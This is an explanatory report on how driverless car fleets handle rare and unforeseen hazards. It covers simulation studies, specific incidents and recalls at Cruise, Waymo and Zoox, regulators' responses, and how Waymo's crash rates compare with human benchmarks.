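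*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video world models for errors of this kind. The researchers used a driving simulator and detailed vehicle-physics software to produce reference videos in which the car's exact motion was known, then measured the motion in the models' videos of the same manoeuvres. Ten of the models came within 20% of the reference score for the car's path. None reached 92% of the reference score for dynamics, which covers whether the car stays within the grip of its tyres and responds correctly when the road surface changes. The best model may have come fairly close, but visual quality was only weakly related to physical accuracy, so a video's appearance was a poor guide to whether the car moved correctly.

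Those tests used ordinary manoeuvres such as emergency braking and lane changes. Collisions may be harder to simulate. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) reports that standard visual checks often miss severe violations of physics in generated scenes. In *WorldLens* (2025), six driving world models averaged between 2.3 and 2.6 out of 10 for physical plausibility.

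These figures do not measure Waymo's model, and Waymo could avoid part of the problem by calculating its own car's motion with conventional physics. That would not help predict whether a wardrobe slides off a roof, which depends on the wardrobe's weight, the friction beneath it and the tension in the straps. Little of this is visible in a video.

World models are also improving quickly. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026, and it simulates collisions and aerodynamics more accurately. Mynavi News (2026) reported that complex physical interactions and long-term consistency were still research problems.

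Even with perfect physics, engineers would have to decide how often the furniture falls in training scenes. A prompt can produce a scene with either outcome, but it doesn't show how often furniture falls on real roads. If it falls in every scene, the car may learn to brake hard behind every badly packed van, and if it never falls, the car may not learn to drop back.

### Whether training on generated scenes improves driving

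The clearest numbers come from academic studies of simpler hazards. For *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) reconstructed ordinary recorded drives in 3D and moved one of the vehicles onto a collision course. Software calculated how the car could brake or swerve to avoid the collision. The researchers then further trained two end-to-end planners on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 real ones.

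*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) describes a software search that steered another vehicle in whatever way was most likely to make a particular planner crash. The search discarded about 15% of scenes because the planner's car could not have avoided a crash. A video model then generated camera footage of 50 scenes for each planner.

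Both teams tested their planners in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that puts vehicles in the car's path and lets the planner respond.

| Study | Planner | Generated training scenes | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theocharous and colleagues | SparseDrive | Vehicles on a collision course | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | UniAD | Vehicles on a collision course | 66.7% | 65.2% |
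| Seyam and colleagues | SparseDrive | Aimed at SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | Aimed at SparseDrive | 37.5% | 30.8% |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | Scripted by hand | 37.5% | 34.3% |

Generated scenes can help, since collisions fell by about half in three of the six rows. The benefit depends heavily on the planner and the scenes, however. UniAD's average path error three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99 in the generated scenes, but it crashed almost as often as before in NeuroNCAP. DiffusionDrive improved only about a third as much when its training scenes targeted another planner's weaknesses. If a planner had learned a general principle of evasion, the choice of training scenes should have mattered less.

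SparseDrive's collision rate before extra training also differed between the two studies, at 52.7% in one and 28.0% in the other, so the final figures are not comparable. Theocharous and colleagues chose the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop tests, which may have made their result look better, because further training made the model worse. The chosen version also followed human drivers less closely in ordinary scenes, where its average error three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. Seyam and colleagues found much smaller changes in normal driving.

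Seyam and colleagues also found that in about 96% of the collisions, the planner had already detected the other vehicle. The planners were weak at deciding what to do, probably because they had learned by imitating drivers who rarely had to make emergency manoeuvres. Simulation can provide that practice. But every threat in both studies was another vehicle, so the results are little evidence of how planners would handle elephants or falling furniture.

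Other projects report gains from simulated data more broadly. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* that generated video improved both perception and driving policies, especially in rare cases. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SimScale* that mixing simulated and real data improved three types of planner. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions, again in simulation, after a planner practised inside a world model.

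Some evidence suggests that such training carries over to real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how the driver-assistance company comma.ai trained a driving policy inside a world model and then used it in real cars. That work concerned driving in general rather than rare events.

None of these studies shows that practice on generated rare scenes reduces crashes on public roads, and such evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose a hazard appears once every 10 million miles, and a fleet drives 100 million miles before the new training and 100 million after. The fleet would meet the hazard about ten times in each period. If training cut the failure rate from a half to a quarter, the expected number of failures would fall from about 5 to 2.5, and chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size.

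A quicker way would be to adapt the test suggested for Alpamayo, in which engineers hold back one kind of hazard from training. They could train the model on generated examples of fallen furniture instead of real ones, then test it on the real recordings.

### Where the abstraction lies

Engineers do much of the abstraction before the car drives anywhere. An engineer who asks for an elephant has already recognised it as a possible road hazard, perhaps by thinking of large animals in general. Kodiak's engineers similarly knew that tyres burst and prepared the truck for it.

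Software can take over some of this work. Seyam and colleagues used a search that found six types of attack no one had specified, including sudden cut-ins and head-on approaches. But it could only vary the steering and acceleration of one vehicle, so it could not have produced a hazard such as a sofa. A language model could suggest a much wider range of hazards for a world model to generate, and people would then check the results.

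The video model generalises in a different way. To show an elephant on an American street, it has to combine what it learned about each, even if no training video contained both. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that learning systems only match new scenes to old examples. However, the video model is a simulator and does not drive the car.

Whether the car's own software uses abstraction depends on how engineers use the scene. If they train the software on generated elephants, a good response to an elephant may only reflect that training. If they keep the scene for testing, and the training data contained no other elephants, a good response would be evidence that the software can apply what it has learned about other animals or obstacles. Waymo describes its generated scenes both as preparation for the car and as a safety benchmark, but does not say which scenes serve which purpose.

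## Fireworks, floods and closed freeways: what driverless fleets did in unfamiliar scenes

Simulation lets developers rehearse the rare events they can think of. On public roads, driverless fleets have also met scenes that their software handled badly, and recall reports and public hearings describe some of these failures in detail. As with debris, these records leave out most successes, but they help explain why a car failed. The software may have missed something that mattered (a failure of perception), detected everything but not connected it with a known kind of danger (a failure of abstraction), or followed a rule that suits most scenes but not that one.

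### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver on Market Street in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, the robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was pinned underneath. The software then began its routine for pulling over after a collision, and the car accelerated to 7 mph, dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs.

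Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that the software had also made earlier mistakes. It did not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and it lost track of her after the impact. It then pulled the car over without taking into account that it had just run someone over.

The missing inference is that the woman may be under the car, so it must stay where it is. She was in front of the car, the car hit her, and no sensor has detected her since. Nobody needs experience of this kind of crash to work that out. The human driver who first hit her drove away, but a human driver who had seen her land in front of the car would probably have realised she might be underneath.

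Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another one. In this case the car's perception failed first, the software did not infer what it could no longer detect, and pulling over then made the injury worse.

California suspended Cruise's permits, and in November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging. A related weakness appeared at Zoox in May 2025, 19 months after the crash. An electric scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that its software could lose track of a person lying next to a car that was stopped or barely moving. Zoox also had a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which gave some protection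 even if the software lost track of the person.

### What a car does when it is unsure

An unsure car can slow down to give its sensors more time to collect evidence, rather than immediately beginning a fallback or asking for remote assistance. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program the cars to stop and ask for help when unsure.

Engineers call the safe state at the end of a fallback a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as one. He thinks a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

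Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and who else needs the road. On a quiet street, it delays the passenger by a few minutes. On a freeway, a surprised driver approaching at 70 mph may need almost 120 metres to stop behind the stationary car. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street may delay an ambulance even if the car itself is in no danger.

Remote staff can resolve some of these situations. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the car's software and offer guidance, and Zoox's remote staff can guide a car as it reverses. Remote staff can also talk to passengers through the speakers, look through the cabin cameras and call 911, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911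 calls and straining first responders*. But they cannot physically wake a passenger, and Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there.

Remote staff cannot always move a car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what firefighters do when a robotaxi is in their way. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Smith adds that the car's software might reject everything the remote staff suggest. Remote assistance also needs a working wireless connection, which a large disaster could cut.

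### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes, however, the software sent a remote operator a request to confirm that the car could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than staff answered them, and cars waited in the road.

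According to Waymo figures reported by SFMTA, 829 of the company's cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two cars, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

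One ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, spending more than two and a half hours on the line in total and 53 minutes on one call. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

The stoppages averaged about 145 an hour, or roughly two for each of 70 operators, which does not explain the delay. Most of the requests may have come within a short period, or requests may have far outnumbered long stoppages. Smith suggests that companies may also be bad at sorting and assigning requests when demand exceeds capacity. Stranded robotaxis were also blocking one another, so an operator's answer could be useless to one car until another had moved.

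The software applied a suitable general rule to each dark traffic light, so the cars did not lack abstraction. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure". The confirmation checks were in effect designed for cars that needed them one at a time, but during a blackout hundreds of cars need them at once.

Human drivers had trouble as well. Police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and the city asked residents to stay at home. But human drivers could cross without asking a remote office for permission, so they were not delayed by a backlog of requests.

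Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. It says it has also improved staffing for major incidents. Fewer human checks should shorten queues, but they also leave more decisions to the software. From July 2026, California law required operators to connect first responders with a human within 30 seconds.

San Francisco had some warning of the hotline problem in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo during an emergency without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

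### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the weather was extreme. The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

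Perception mostly worked, since the software had identified the water as possibly impassable. The recall report describes the fault as slowing without stopping on faster roads, and gives no cause. The software may have avoided stopping because following traffic might hit the car. That would be reasonable for a large puddle, but a car that cannot tell how deep the water is should treat it as deep. The case resembles the KITScenes example in which a model described a closed lane correctly and then planned a path straight ahead.

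Human drivers make the same mistake often enough that the US National Weather Service has a slogan for it, "Turn Around Don't Drown". A careful driver can estimate the water's depth from the height of the kerb or from how far the water reaches up a parked car. There is no record of whether other drivers turned back at that spot in San Antonio.

Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars away from fast roads where and when flooding was likely. The company's staff, rather than the cars, anticipated the hazard. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

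The restrictions applied to faster roads. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, describes a passenger escaping through a window after the car drove into floodwater. Waymo had published its simulated clip of a flooded cul-de-sac in February, so the company had considered the hazard well before its cars encountered these floods.

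### Smoke and fireworks

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to an active fire scene. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet put out cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed. First responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

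Zoox describes this mainly as a failure of perception, because the software might not detect heavy smoke and respond to it. A more general rule, never to drive faster than the visible road allows, could have kept the car out even if the software had no category for smoke. A driver who follows that rule will slow down for smoke, fog, dust or glare without having to identify any of them. The hard braking suggests the car was going too fast for what its sensors could detect, although Zoox does not give its speed.

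The filing does not describe how human drivers behaved at the fire. The crew put out cones afterwards, so they apparently did not trust the smoke alone to keep traffic away. Zoox took extra steps to keep its cars away from active fires while it worked on new software. It found no similar event in its records.

Two weeks later, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. As the crowd went home, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* attributes these details to the New York Times. A passenger said her car smelled as if it was burning before it stalled at the next intersection. A weaker source, the design company ZURB's blog post *NHTSA to robotaxi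 makers*, reports that people had been lighting illegal fireworks in the intersection where one Waymo drove over a firework. It also reports that other cars ran out of charge while idling in traffic.

The fireworks are closer than the blackout to the unforeseen hazards critics have in mind. A lit firework is small and may look like litter, but a human driver can often recognise the danger because the people nearby have lit something and moved back to watch. The driver would then have a reason to wait before anything explodes.

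Waymo does not appear to have published what its software detected. The software may have missed the fireworks, which would be a failure of perception, or detected them and treated them as harmless debris, which would be a failure of abstraction. The reports give no figures for how many human drivers ran over fireworks that night.

The traffic jam was much easier to foresee, because the holiday falls on the same date every year. A human taxi driver would expect slow traffic and charge the car beforehand. A robotaxi fleet manager can do the same for thousands of cars without any new ability in the driving software.

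### Closed freeways

On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and entered construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Because these closures had been planned, Waymo could respond partly by giving its cars better information about them. On 18 May, seven more Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

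Passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up as several lanes merged and drove through a construction zone, despite signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased it until it left the highway.

If the May entries happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and not because it failed to recognise the construction zones, it was following a rule that did not fit the scene. Keeping clear of merging traffic is normally sensible, but software that puts this first may rate an empty closed lane as the safest place to go. A person would understand that the lane is empty because there may be workers further along it.

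The software update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when the software detected that it might be in one. This helps with unfamiliar layouts, because the car no longer has to be certain before it becomes more cautious. Every car had the update by 29 June.

Freeway closures continued to cause trouble in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo had restricted where its cars could go, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. None of the 11 entries led to a collision or injury.

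The best-known incident took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic on a freeway. The aim was to clear debris from the road, according to *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a repost site. A Waymo drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

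Of these events, this one allows the clearest comparison with people, because the human drivers in the same scene had stopped. There were no cones or signs, but they could infer from the patrol cars and everyone else's behaviour that the police did not want anyone to pass. The Waymo was trying to pass the officers who were keeping traffic away from the debris. Its software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, or recognised them and still treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. The turn signal fits the second explanation, but confirming it would require Waymo's logs.

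On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the ban covers both testing and passenger service without a driver, and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

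### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo issued another recall in November over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a crash in May at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, the car recognised the officer's signal to stop and did so, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

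The software stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

In this crash, as in the Cruise and Zoox cases, the software failed to account for something important after the sensors lost sight of it. People learn as infants that hidden things still exist, and drivers apply this to pedestrians under cars and officers behind traffic without being taught each case. The three cases support the critics better than most of the critics' own examples do, because they suggest that the software lacked a general principle and not just a record of similar scenes.

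Tracking programs commonly keep estimating a pedestrian's position for a short time after a parked van hides them, so these three cases do not show that software cannot apply the principle. The companies' software apparently did not extend that ability far enough.

### How a repair reaches every car

Recalls of driverless fleets rarely involve a visit to a garage. Waymo and Zoox own their cars, so they can change the software on all of them and notify the regulator without contacting any owners. Zoox followed the usual steps after the scooter crash. It stopped all its driverless cars, found the cause, wrote an update, and tested it in simulation and on vehicles. It installed the update 13 days after the crash, following a further safety check.

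| Recall | Cars | First response | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox: person lying beside the car | 270 | Stopped all driverless cars | 13 days after the crash |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | Restricted where and when cars run | In development at the time of filing |
| Waymo: freeway construction | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving | On every car six weeks after the May entries |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | 105 | Kept cars away from active fires | On every car the following month |
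| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped freeway driving | In development at the end of November |
| Waymo: officers directing traffic | 4,488 | None reported | About six months after the crash |

Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026) reports that the smoke update was completed. The first response was often to keep the cars away from the hazard, which protects people quickly but does not make the software any better at handling it.

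These updates can change thousands of cars in days, whereas a human driver who learns from a flooded road teaches at most a few friends. But the cars also share their faults. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle in Phoenix. A Waymo wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo made the same error and hit the same pickup.

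A software update can also reach every car without solving the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). FreightWaves reports that Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations by then, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

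A stopped school bus is an everyday scene with an explicit rule, so the failure is weak evidence of how the cars handle unforeseen hazards. The freeway closures are closer to Koopman's heavy-tail problem. Police and construction crews can close a lane with many combinations of cones, signs, patrol cars and work vehicles. The June update may have fixed only the cars' handling of closures like those Waymo had already seen. Waymo attributed the autumn entries to unusual circumstances, which fits that explanation but does not confirm it.

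### The dispute over "edge case"

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It rejects the idea that such scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and calls the cars' inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use that term when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough.

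Morrison asked developers to work on the problem immediately and arranged to meet them by the end of the month. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a press release issued with the letter, NHTSA said it had begun work on performance standards for driverless cars.

In February, San Francisco's SFMTA had similarly argued that regulators should require plans for power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters, because these will happen whatever companies call them. Smith also described the blackout conditions as unusual but foreseeable.

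The two sides partly mean different things by "edge case". Entrepreneur defines it as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it. Few of the events of 2026 meet that definition. Waymo had written rules for dark traffic lights and had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, so it had thought about blackouts and emergency scenes. By Koopman's broader definition, an emergency scene could be common on the road and still be an edge case for the software. The developer would then need better data or a more general rule.

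How rare a scene seems also depends on how many trips a driver or fleet makes. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 passed an active emergency scene, its fleet would meet about 50 of them every week. At that rate, a person who made 1,000 trips a year would meet about one every ten years, but would still be expected to pull over for the ambulance the first time.

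Waymo told CNN that the reported incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to Maxwell, and the company points to its low rate of serious crashes. But most rides do not involve an emergency, so a share of all rides is a poor measure of how well the cars handle one. A better measure would be the share of emergency scenes that the cars passed without getting in the way. Calculating it would require company records of all such scenes, including those that went well. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the detailed records of its stoppages during the blackout, and SFMTA has asked California's utilities commission to reject that claim.

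## Waymo's crash record: how much rare events weigh in safety

Most failures that driverless fleets reported in unfamiliar scenes injured nobody, and they occurred in a very small part of the driving. A driver who copes badly with strange events can still be safer than average by making few mistakes in ordinary traffic. Waymo's crash record is the best available test of this.

### Waymo's own figures

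By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone. That works out at about 183 crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

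| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. It is much narrower for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

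Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place. The crash record therefore includes some of the harm that results when a car stops because it is unsure.

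### How the human benchmark works

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and then makes several adjustments.

One correction to the human benchmark accounts for crashes that people don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not apply the correction to its benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes.

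Waymo also adjusts for location. Busy districts have more crashes, so it gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. The resulting benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's own crash rate. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The larger reduction in San Francisco (90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix) therefore comes from the higher human rate there, not from better driving by Waymo.

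Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver.

The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Some critics say the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, braking would reduce total crashes by about 12%.

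Insurance data also suggest that newer cars explain little of the gap. A study of 25 million driverless miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

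### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

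Until 2025, companies had to report even a self-driving car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the two sets of records comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted any crash that deployed an airbag, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, 22% met this standard.

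The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. With so few crashes, the estimate is uncertain, and the true reduction compared with human drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

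The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's 90%, partly because the studies cover different years and IIHS included crashes without injuries. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably adds to the difference.

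Waymo's cars and the human drivers also drove on different streets. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. People are less likely to be hurt at low speeds, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drove.

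IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the federal reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues also consider sorting crash reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles, so it provides no evidence about freeway safety. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also cannot account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

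Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that a robotaxi helps to cause without making contact itself, because police databases list only the vehicles that made contact. Understanding AI describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA but would exclude it from the comparison.

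Crash statistics do not include patients whose ambulances arrive late. Koopman (2024) refers to 74 robotaxi incidents involving San Francisco's fire department, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Such incidents affect the crash rate only if the robotaxi also hits something. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, acknowledges that an assessment of driving can cover more than crash risk.

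The figures also include the effect of remote assistance, so they measure the safety of what Koopman calls a hybrid of computer and human driver, which is what matters to passengers and other road users. They are less useful for judging the software's ability to reason, because people helped with some of its hardest scenes.

### How many miles would prove safety

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They began with a fleet that has no failures at all. If the chance of a failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is

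(1 − F)ⁿ

If F is high, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%. For small values of F, this gives

upper bound on F ≈ 3 / n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

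Waymo has now driven almost that far, but with at least one death. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was fatally hit by an oncoming car. The formula counts deaths regardless of fault, so with one death the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles if the fleet's rate were the same as the human one. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

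The formula assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that future miles will be like past ones. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that any software update or change in the surroundings may make earlier experience less relevant. Moving onto freeways breaks the assumption more obviously, because merging at 65 mph involves risks that are absent from city streets. Waymo also starts with almost no relevant miles in a new city with snow.

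Even when the assumptions hold, the bound applies to failures per mile, which can be low just because a car rarely meets a hazard. If a hazard appears once every 50 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have met it about five times. If the cars handled all five safely, their true chance of failing could still be as high as 45%, since a car that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through five in a row.

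Researchers can learn more from each mile by studying close calls. They fit a statistical curve to the most dangerous moments in ordinary driving and extend it to estimate how often collisions would happen. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that this can require much less driving than waiting for crashes, but that the estimate depends heavily on how researchers measure danger. The method is little help with a hazard that no car in the fleet has met, because there are no close calls to study.

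### Estimating what a fleet has not yet met

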